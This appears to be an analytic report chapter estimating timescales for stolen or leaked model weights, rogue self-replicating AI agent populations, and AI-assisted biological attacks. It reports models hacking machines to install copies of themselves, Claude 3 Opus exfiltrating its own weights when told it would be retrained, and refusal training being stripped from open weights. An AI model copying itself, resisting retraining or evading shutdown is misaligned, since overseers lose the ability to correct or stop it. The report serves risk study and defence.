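The American research organization RAND (2024) counts at least one leading model, and arguably a second, whose weights leaked beyond recovery. People who already had access to the weights caused both leaks. Estimates of how fast a theft by a foreign state would unfold have to come from arithmetic, other kinds of espionage, and models that developers published on purpose.

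The ranges below are estimates, and some of the stages can overlap.

| Stage | Secret theft by a state | Public leak |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | months to years, or no time with an insider | usually none, since the leaker has access |
| Copying the file out | hours to months | hours |
| Discovery by the developer | months to years, if ever | hours to days |
| Passing on or publishing | may never happen | minutes to publish, a day or two to become irreversible |
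| Running the model | hours to weeks | hours to weeks |
| Removing safeguards | minutes to weeks | minutes to weeks |
| First serious misuse | possibly days | weeks to months |

### Gaining access

RAND interviewed security specialists from government and industry and listed 38 ways someone might get access to a model's weights. Attackers have already used most of them against other targets. RAND doesn't say how long each takes, but the time depends mainly on who the thief is. An employee who works with the weights has access from the start. Outsiders can sometimes get into a company's business systems within hours, as Cathedral's agents did at Anthropic, but further barriers normally protect the weights. A state may be willing to spend years recruiting an employee or getting its own candidate hired.

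RAND also defined five levels of security. A developer at the first level can keep out amateurs, and one at the third can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. The fifth is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that some of the necessary measures could take years to put in place. A first version of a detailed standard for that level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026, but a developer that learns a foreign intelligence service is after its weights still can't reach the fifth level within a month.

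The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026, nine days after the company found a recorder behind a conference-room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the engineer had planted it a few days before it was found. The engineer had worked there since July 2025, about 14 months before the discovery, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The engineer pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November.

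People in that room discussed unpublished research, which a microphone can pick up even though it can't capture a weights file of several terabytes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference matters for timing. Stolen weights give the thief "immediate, deployable capability". Someone with a stolen training technique still has to train a model, which takes computing power, data and engineers. However, a good technique can improve several generations of models, while a stolen model soon falls behind newer ones.

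### Copying the file out

The minimum time to copy a model over a network is

copying time = file size ÷ bandwidth.

Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 2.2 hours. At a tenth of that speed, it takes about 22 hours.

A model's file size is its number of parameters (learned numbers) multiplied by the storage each one needs. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is by far the largest open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, it would take up 2.8 terabytes.

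| Outgoing speed | 1 terabyte | 2.8 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 26 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 259 days |

A developer's last chance to prevent the loss of model weights is while they are being copied. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop its run in September 2026, and in that time a thief with a gigabit connection could have copied a terabyte. At 10 megabits per second, the thief would still have needed more than nine days to finish.

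Limiting outgoing traffic stretches the theft of model weights from hours to weeks. Theft is still possible, but the security team has those weeks to notice an unusual transfer. RAND includes limits enforced by hardware in its fourth security level because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a limit enforced only in software.

The specialists RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be very useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would not work and would severely restrict legitimate use. Part of the disagreement may come from the different places where a limit could apply. A model that writes 50 tokens (word fragments) per second for one user sends out roughly 1,600 bits per second. A limit of one megabit per second therefore leaves room for about 600 simultaneous users, enough for many research teams. A public service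 with a million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief using all of that capacity could take a terabyte in under an hour and a half. To protect a service of this size, the developer would have to set limits on individual machines or small groups of them.

Network limits don't help if someone carries the weights out on a storage drive, or if a less protected copy exists elsewhere in the company. RAND's specialists also disagreed about how many employees should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

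### Secret thefts

A state that has stolen a leading model has good reasons to keep the theft secret. Publishing the weights would give them to its rivals and alert the developer, which could then look for the intruder.

The developer may not find out for a long time. RAND writes that most intrusions by groups of this kind last for years before being discovered. Many of its government specialists said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Mandiant's figure for espionage cases is much shorter, at 122 days, but it covers only detected intrusions. Neither figure is specific to model weights. Terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a few stolen documents, so a developer that monitors its network well might find out sooner.

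Wasil and colleagues describe such a theft in their second scenario. An American developer has built a model it considers too dangerous to use without better safeguards, and plans to pause for at least a few months to develop them. During the pause, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. The developer's caution then no longer protects anyone, because the thief is continuing the work without those safeguards.

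Wasil and colleagues conclude that governments should concentrate on prevention, since weights "cannot be 'unreleased'". Once the weights are out, they write, the remaining option may be to coordinate with everyone who holds a copy. After a secret theft, a single government might hold all the stolen copies. It might agree to keep them secure or to refrain from certain uses, even if nobody could verify that it had deleted every copy. It would also have its own interest in preventing a second theft. A secret theft therefore leaves time for diplomacy if the victim discovers it.

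### The LLaMA leak and other public leaks

Publicly leaked weights spread much faster. Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. On 3 March, a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the internet forum 4chan. The Verge reported the leak on 8 March. On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest version on a MacBook. Within days, other people had it working on less powerful machines.

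On 13 March a team at Stanford University presented Alpaca, which it had made by training the smallest model further to follow instructions. This cost less than $600. The team had obtained its copy of the model from Meta, but anyone with the leaked files could have done similar work.

Meta asked websites to take copies down, without much success. The four LLaMA models together were about 235 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second home connection could download in a little over five hours. If everyone with a copy kept passing it on at that speed, to one new person at a time, the number of copies would double every 5.2 hours, reaching about 25 after one day and 600 after two. The real spread was certainly less regular. Still, a developer that noticed such a leak over a weekend would probably be too late to contain it by Monday, even if every government cooperated.

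RAND's second, arguable case involved the French company Mistral. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a strong model to Hugging Face, and three days later Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases the developer knew about the leak within days because it was public.

### Running the model

According to RAND, a thief who has stolen a model's weights needs only two other things to run it, computing power and the model's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit). The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a model like GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

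A state with a suitable data centre could probably have a stolen model working within hours or days. It might need weeks if the developer designed the model for unusual chips and the thief had to write new software.

Whether people without a data centre can run a stolen or leaked model depends on its size. The smallest LLaMA model had 7 billion parameters and fitted into about 4 gigabytes after compression. A model as large as Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, so just holding it in memory would require 44 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Criminals can rent suitable machines instead, but they would have to pay a company that may ask questions.

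Governments can also still control hardware after a leak. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to the uranium in nuclear weapons, and recommends that states track the most advanced chips and stop them from being smuggled to terrorists. The comparison works better for chips than for weights, because weights can be copied like any other file. It becomes weaker as small models that don't need advanced chips improve. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the best models.

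### Removing the safeguards

Some safeguards are lost as soon as the weights are stolen, because the weights don't include them. A developer can monitor conversations, filter answers and ban users only on its own service.

The safeguards that remain in the weights are mostly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, says that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. In the fastest measured cases, Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research removed it in 2024 from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in one minute and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 30 minutes, each on a single graphics processor. The largest models of 2026 have up to 40 times as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter version and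 need far more hardware, but removal would probably still take a skilled team only hours or days.

Open-weight releases show how soon modified versions reach the public:

- DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. The American company Perplexity published a version on 18 February, 29 days later, which it had trained to answer questions that are politically sensitive in China.
- OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. Within ten days, the researcher Jack Morris had published a version of the smaller one that had lost much of its training to refuse.

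Neither modification was an attempt to cause harm. Perplexity's 29 days also include collecting training data and checking that the model had kept its other abilities, which a less careful user could skip. Publication dates give only an upper limit on the time to the first modification, since people who modify a model for their own use don't announce it.

Models often have few effective safeguards to remove. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the hacking abilities of two leading open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software for attacks, although the model resisted some kinds of manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models. A thief might also take a version that never had full safeguards, such as one for internal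 testing.

### First serious misuse

The start of misuse is much harder to date. On 26 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, a ransomware program that used the smaller gpt-oss model to write parts of its own code. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype. No victim had lost any files, so the three weeks measure the time from release to a working demonstration.

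Real attackers were using cheap open models by autumn 2026, about three months after GLM-5.2 came out in June, though it is unclear how much they relied on GLM-5.2 itself. Together the two cases suggest that serious misuse follows publication by weeks to months. The true interval could be shorter, because investigators first have to discover an attack and then identify the model without account records to help them.

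Published models are also an imperfect guide to stolen ones. They come with instructions and ready-made software, and thousands of people try them in the first week. After a leak, outsiders have to work out more for themselves, so misuse might take somewhat longer. A state that has stolen a model for a particular purpose could move faster than people using a published or leaked one, since it has specialists waiting and may have chosen its targets in advance.

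Cost does little to limit misuse. When AISI had models attack a simulated company network, a long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer version, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

Skill still limits some attackers. AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model, until about the eleventh step and then stalled. An expert could have helped it continue, but a beginner might not have been able to. The simulation had no defenders, so real networks should be harder to attack.

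Defenders can use the same models, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 in July. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who doubts that this offsets their use by attackers. A ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defences.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

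A theft matters less once anyone can download an equally capable model. The lag between the best closed and best open models therefore limits how long a stolen model gives its holder a capability others lack.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag in overall ability had averaged four months since January. Its latest estimate for hacking ability, from October, is six to seven months. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months overall and four in hacking.

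Other tests show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to what a model can do in an unfamiliar situation.

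These lags are measured from a closed model's release, but a thief might take the model earlier. A state that stole a model three months before its release would be seven months ahead of open models in overall ability, and nine or ten months ahead in hacking. The lead would be longer if the developer had decided never to release the model, or if the model was an unusually large advance. AISI warns that its measurements don't show whether open models will soon match the jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

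Suppose instead that a state steals a model on the day of its release and the developer discovers the theft after 122 days, Mandiant's figure for espionage. By then open models would, on average, have caught up in overall ability, though not yet in hacking. Criminals would soon have something comparable whether or not the state published the weights. The state would have had four months to use the model in secret and could have spent them building a better one.

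## What limits the growth of a rogue AI agent population

A stolen or leaked model does nothing until somebody runs it, but an agent could find a computer, install and run a copy of itself there, and leave the copy to do the same. Nobody has publicly reported a rogue agent population like this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 don't qualify, because OpenAI had started them all on its own computers.

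Copying a model takes minutes or hours, so the speed of growth depends mainly on how quickly the copies can get chips to run on. They could rent chips, which takes money, and growth would then probably take months or years. They could also break into computers that have suitable chips, in which case growth could take hours but would stop when they ran out of such computers.

### How a population could start

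*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits the research organization METR with introducing the concept of "rogue replication" in 2024. METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

A population could start when people release self-replicating agents on purpose, as criminals release worms, or when an agent starts copying itself on its own initiative. Air and colleagues cite one experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure and had access to a computer cluster. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. But Britain's AI Security Institute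 had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025. Deliberate release therefore looks more likely for now, especially since anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed model would first have to get hold of its own weights.

AI companies now give replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's rules once made it a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a different category, so it no longer holds up a release.

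METR's recent work is broader. Its *Progress Report* (2025) covers the risk of losing control of leading AI systems across the industry, the capabilities that could lead to this, and how well automated monitors work. In May 2026 METR published a report on whether agents could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, which 80,000 Hours discusses in *Landmark new METR report*. An agent inside a company would already be surrounded by chips that someone else pays for, so lack of money would not slow it down.

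### Growth on rented chips

An agent that rents its chips would have to earn more than it spends to survive. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that support themselves financially, lists their expenses as running the model, computing power, storage and transaction fees. The agent would take payments into a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled, and it would depend on suppliers that accept cryptocurrency.

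It could spend whatever was left on more copies. Suppose that all copies earn and cost the same, put their whole surplus into new copies, and can set these up at once for nothing. Then

monthly growth = (revenue − cost) ÷ cost − share shut down.

If a copy of a rogue agent costs $1,500 a month to run and earns $2,000, the remaining $500 pays for a third of another copy. If rental companies and the authorities shut down 10% of the copies each month, the population grows by about 23% a month and doubles every 3.3 months. Growing from 100 copies to a million takes 13.3 doublings, which is more than three and a half years.

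These figures are only an illustration, and small changes to them make a large difference:

| Monthly revenue per copy | Shut down each month | Monthly growth | Doubling time | From 100 to 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 10% | −10% | never | never |
| $2,000 | 30% | 3% | 21 months | 23 years |
| $2,000 | 10% | 23% | 3.3 months | 3.7 years |
| $2,500 | 10% | 57% | 1.5 months | 1.7 years |
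| $3,000 | 10% | 90% | 1.1 months | 1.2 years |

Raising revenue by a quarter, from $2,000 to $2,500, more than halves the doubling time. The growth rate depends on the profit margin, and when the margin is small, a little extra revenue makes growth much faster. Revenue is also the most uncertain number, since no rogue agent has a public record of earnings.

Air and colleagues put the rent of an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $730 to $1,460 for a month of continuous use. One A100 can run Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has about 119 gigabytes of weights, so it needs two of the newer H100 chips, which together cost $3,650 to $5,840 a month. Copies of the larger model would have to earn more than twice as much as copies of the smaller one to stay in operation. A population therefore has an incentive to use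 the smallest model that can earn enough to cover its rent.

Chip rents could also rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for what AI models produce is growing faster than supply, so rogue copies would have to bid against ordinary companies for scarce chips. If the monthly cost in the example rose from $1,500 to $1,800, the population would grow by only 1% a month and take more than five years to double.

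Setup work slows growth too. A new copy needs an account with a rental company, working software, and customers or victims. If setup cost $500 per copy, the doubling time would rise from 3.3 months to five. *Self-Sovereign Agent* also predicts that an agent would keep reserves for bad months. If the copies saved half of their surplus, the population would take almost 11 months to double, even with free setup.

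Competition would also limit growth. Copies of the same model offer the same work and attempt the same frauds, so each new copy leaves less for the others. They would also compete with legitimate agents, which don't have to hide. A million copies each earning $2,000 a month would need to bring in $24 billion a year, almost four times the $6.3 billion that hackers stole from Binance in October 2026. If the total income available to them were $100 million a month, growth would stop at about 60,000 copies. Each would earn around $1,650 a month, just enough to pay its own costs and replace the copies that were shut down.

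The weakest assumption in the model is that money comes in steadily. A single theft of $100 million in cryptocurrency would pay for nearly 67,000 copies for a month, while steady growth from 100 copies would take about two and a half years to reach that number. The thieves would still have to find companies willing to rent tens of thousands of chips to a stranger, and an order of that size is hard to hide. But a sudden windfall could bring the population to that size years sooner than the 3.3-month doubling time implies.

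### Shutdowns and new arrivals

In the main example, the population stops growing if a third of the copies are shut down every month. The authorities would not have to track down each copy separately, because copies that rent from the same company or pay from linked wallets could lose their machines on the same day.

Shutdowns tend to remove the rogue copies that are easiest to find. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) compares this with antibiotics, which can kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant strains to cause later infections. If the copies pass on their instructions and working notes, those that hide well will pass on their methods, and the same effort by the authorities will catch a smaller share each month.

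Cadotte also proves that the total number of rogue copies can keep growing while every family of them is dying out, provided that new ones keep arriving. Suppose that rogue copies decline by 10% a month, as in the first row of the table, but 1,000 new ones appear each month because people release them or because they stray from legitimate systems. The population settles at 10,000, where monthly losses equal arrivals. If the legitimate systems that produce the strays are expanding, the number of strays can grow without limit. In that situation, hunting down individual copies achieves less than stopping the supply.

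As with chains of incidents, a rogue AI population grows only if each copy produces more than one other on average before it is shut down. The research group EleutherAI lists this "reproduction number" for autonomous replication among the quantities that researchers still need to estimate.

### Palisade's tests on stolen machines

An agent that breaks into other people's computers doesn't pay to use them, so it can multiply as fast as it can break in and install itself. Air and colleagues at the American group Palisade Research used more than 1,000 runs to test whether current models can do this.

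In the basic setup, an agent ran on one machine while a second machine hosted a website with a single, fairly simple security flaw. The researchers told the agent to break into the second machine and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. They gave it no further help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Released | Success rate |
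|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | – | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The rates exclude runs in which a model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time, though rewording the request could get around these refusals.

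The Qwen models were better at breaking into computers than at copying themselves onto them. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took full control of the target in 64% of runs but produced a working copy in only 19%. Failures after the break-in usually happened because file transfers timed out or the agent filled its context window. Better software might fix both problems. UK AISI had already found in 2025 that models were good at obtaining computing power but weak at replicating onto it and keeping their access.

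Air and colleagues also tried a chain, in which each copy attacked the next machine. They rented four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first one. The model copied itself three times in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, before the researchers ended the experiment. They found that a copy generally took 30 to 60 minutes.

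Palisade has turned these results into a public simulator. According to the website Live in the Future, it gives a theoretical maximum for Claude Opus 4.6 of 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which Palisade presents as an upper bound and not as a realistic forecast. The number is roughly what one gets from 16 rounds of 45 minutes in which every copy tries to make another and 81% succeed:

1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,000.

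That calculation treats each new copy as if it were as capable as Opus, but Opus installed Qwen in the experiment. At Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's 19% success rate, the same 16 rounds would turn one copy into about 16. In the longer chains, Qwen's success rate fell to 9% on the second target and 6% on the third. At 6%, one copy would become two or three after 12 hours. The success rate accounts for the entire difference between 13,000 copies and three, and it was also the number that changed most between model generations.

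Even at the upper bound on its growth rate, the agent population would take 53 minutes to double, compared with 8.5 seconds for the Slammer worm, because an agent has to transfer many gigabytes and get a model running on the new machine. A population that doubles about every hour would still grow far too fast for an organization that takes days to notice an intruder.

The number of suitable machines may limit the population more than how fast it spreads. Suppose 1,000 computers in the world are reachable, badly protected and powerful enough to run the model. At the simulator's pace, the copies would control half of them after about nine hours, and then growth would slow sharply. They could spread further only by finding new security flaws, switching to a smaller model that runs on ordinary machines, or using the stolen computers to earn money and rent more. In the last case, starting with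 1,000 stolen machines would put the rented population 11 months ahead of one that started with 100 copies.

### What success against weak targets does not show

Palisade's agents attacked deliberately vulnerable machines. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, described the test environments as "like soft jelly". The websites on these machines had none of the usual defenses, such as web application firewalls or intrusion detection systems. They also stored login details for the whole machine in places where real websites rarely keep them.

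The researchers also gave the agent the address of a machine with suitable chips, which it would have to find for itself on the open internet. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding servers that have such chips and can be reached and broken into, but they did not test this. Only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable chips today, though that share is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

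As a rough calculation, suppose that one attempt in a thousand succeeds against real machines and that a copy makes one attempt an hour. If the machine's owner discovers the copy after 14 days, Mandiant's median dwell time, it will have made 336 attempts. On average, three copies would leave about one successor, so the population would die out. To sustain the population, each copy would need to succeed about once in 336 attempts. We can't tell from Palisade's results whether a real success rate would be above or below that. The copies might also make many attempts at once, which would lower the success rate they need.

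Owners might also discover the copies sooner. Making a new copy involves a very large file transfer, and running it keeps an expensive chip busy, which anyone who pays for that chip has reason to notice. Air and colleagues acknowledge these signals but point out that large transfers and busy chips are normal in AI work, and that their agents did not always move the files the same way.

Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were not very alarmed. One of them, Watkins, considered self-replication "probably less urgent" for now than ordinary hacking, ransomware and stolen passwords. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that we are quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. The tests support Ladish's claim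 that an AI could copy itself, but they provide no evidence on whether thousands of suitable computers are open to attack.

Palisade's weak targets don't show that stronger ones are safe. Palisade used general-purpose software and did not train any model for the task. In July, OpenAI's agents got through a real company's defences within days, though there were hundreds of agents and they did not need to install themselves there.

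### A faster scenario

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, another writer's variation on the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, describes rogue agents spreading much faster than in the rental example. In this scenario, the first wave begins in mid-2026, after the release of a sufficiently capable open-weight model. Some people deploy it carelessly, while others send out copies with cryptocurrency and instructions to multiply. The number of rogue AIs reaches about 100,000 by November 2026 and about a million by April 2027.

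Growing tenfold in those five months means doubling every month and a half, which the rental model produces if each copy earns about $2,500 a month. The first months are harder to explain, because going from 100 copies to 100,000 between June and November would require the population to double every two weeks and each copy to earn about $6,100 a month, four times its costs. The scenario partly avoids this problem because people give many of the agents money at the start.

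November 2026 has passed without any public sign of such a population. Some copies could be hidden, but 100,000 of them living partly on crime should have left many victims and much evidence. The technical premise has held up better than the predicted number, since Palisade had shown by May 2026 that open-weight models could copy themselves, at least onto weak targets. This suggests that growth is limited by a lack of income, accessible machines or people who want to release such agents, though it isn't clear which.

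The scenario also defines rogue AI broadly. In November, 70% of its rogue AIs exist to earn money, and most of these send some of it to the people or companies that released them. Another 20% conduct cyberwarfare and started with resources from states. Many of these agents have an owner who might be found and persuaded to stop, which would make the problem easier for diplomats than if the agents had no owners.

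Governments in the scenario can't remove every copy without closing most data centres, so they target the most harmful copies and make companies that rent out computing power check their customers' identities. Many agents get around the checks by hacking, stealing identities or paying people to help. In one episode, a rental company notices unusually large jobs paid for in cryptocurrency and realizes a powerful AI may be running on its machines. Someone there copies the model's weights and sells access instead of telling the authorities, who would probably have confiscated the weights without compensation. If this is realistic, a government could learn of a rogue population earlier by paying companies that report one.

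In a reply to a reader, the writer apparently accepts that even in this scenario the population could never exceed a few million, because most of the copies by then run such a large model.

### How large a population could the world's chips support?

Global AI computing capacity passed the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A million copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, each running on two H100s, would have needed about 13% of that capacity, which would have raised chip rental prices and been hard to miss. A hundred thousand copies would have needed a little over 1%.

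The world's capacity for running AI agents is growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions of cheaper ones. A rogue population of one million would be 1% of 100 million agents.

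If the world's capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, it will double about every five and a half months. The rogue population in the rental example doubles every 3.3 months, so its share of that capacity would double only about every eight months. The population would probably take years to crowd out legitimate users, which would give the authorities years to look for it.

But a rogue population could do serious harm while its share was still tiny. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At the growth rate in the rental example, a population of 100 would reach 700 in nine months.

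## The timescale of a biological emergency involving AI assistance

A contagious disease spreads far more slowly than a computer worm. Infections by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, while early estimates of the doubling time for COVID-19 cases ranged from under three days to about a week. An attacker would also need months or years of preparation before infecting anyone. An AI model could help with some of that preparation, but after the release, how fast the disease spreads depends on how it behaves in the body and how often people meet.

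Such an emergency has six stages, some of which overlap. The lengths below are rough estimates based on past attacks and outbreaks, none of which involved AI.

| Stage | Rough length | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | months to years | Yes, mainly the planning and computer work |
| Release | hours to days | Hardly |
| Incubation | days to weeks, rarely years | No |
| Spread, if the disease is contagious | weeks to months | Only by making the disease more transmissible |
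| Detection | days to months | Possibly, for defenders |
| Response | days for drugs in stock, about a year for a new vaccine | Partly |

### Whether AI speeds up preparation

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier spent several years working on biological weapons. It had money and trained scientists, yet there is no record of anyone falling ill from its biological attacks. Knowledge from books was evidently not enough, and researchers have since tested whether an AI model can supply the skill the sect lacked.

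*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other had only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus.

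Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI helped with one of the three, growing cells, which the AI group completed about six days earlier on average. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

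Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

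A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory points slightly the other way. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees without laboratory experience a harmless task that takes about three days. Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI sometimes slowed people down because they had to search its long answers for what they needed. A different version of the AI, which the researchers tried while planning the study, often told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

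AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan. It also estimated that AI could cut one specialized design step from weeks to days.

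AISI considers AI more useful for laboratory work than Hong and colleagues do. In its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the cell-growing task. Success might also have led to more AI use in AISI's studies, since people whose experiments are going well have more reason to keep asking questions.

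*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks, and suggests that wrong answers from the AI explain part of the disappointing result in Cambridge. Of 60 people with AI who reached one design step, only 29 ended up with a design that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) then succeeded at the bench. These 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily have raised the others to the same rate. But models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, so a repeat of the trial today might find a larger effect.

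Trials like this one can be too slow to keep up with new models. The Cambridge trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out during its eight weeks in the laboratory, according to a co-author's post for METR (2026). The results appeared another six months later. A government that relied on them in December 2026 would be judging models that were well over a year old.

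Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. The arithmetic is the same as for intrusion campaigns, where AI shortens only part of the work. Suppose a year of preparation includes two months of planning and ten months of laboratory work. If AI makes the planning ten times as fast, the total falls only to 10.2 months. If it also halves the laboratory work by preventing failed attempts, the total falls to 5.2 months. Further progress in laboratory work would therefore save much more time than further progress in planning.

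AI could also make attacks more frequent by helping people succeed who would otherwise have given up. That would be serious even if each attack took as long as before.

The authorities have the most time to prevent an attack during the preparation stage, but only if they know about it. An AI company may notice a customer's suspicious questions, and its safeguards can slow the customer down. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get around one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. A novice would need far longer, except with an open-weight model, whose safeguards are easy to remove.

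### Attacks that don't spread from person to person

Anthrax is not contagious in practice, so an attack can harm only the people it exposes. The time available to help them depends mostly on the incubation period, the time from infection to the first symptoms.

In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and politicians. The first known letters were postmarked 18 September. On 4 October, 16 days later, investigators confirmed the first case, in a resident of Palm Beach County, Florida. *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) describes the investigation.

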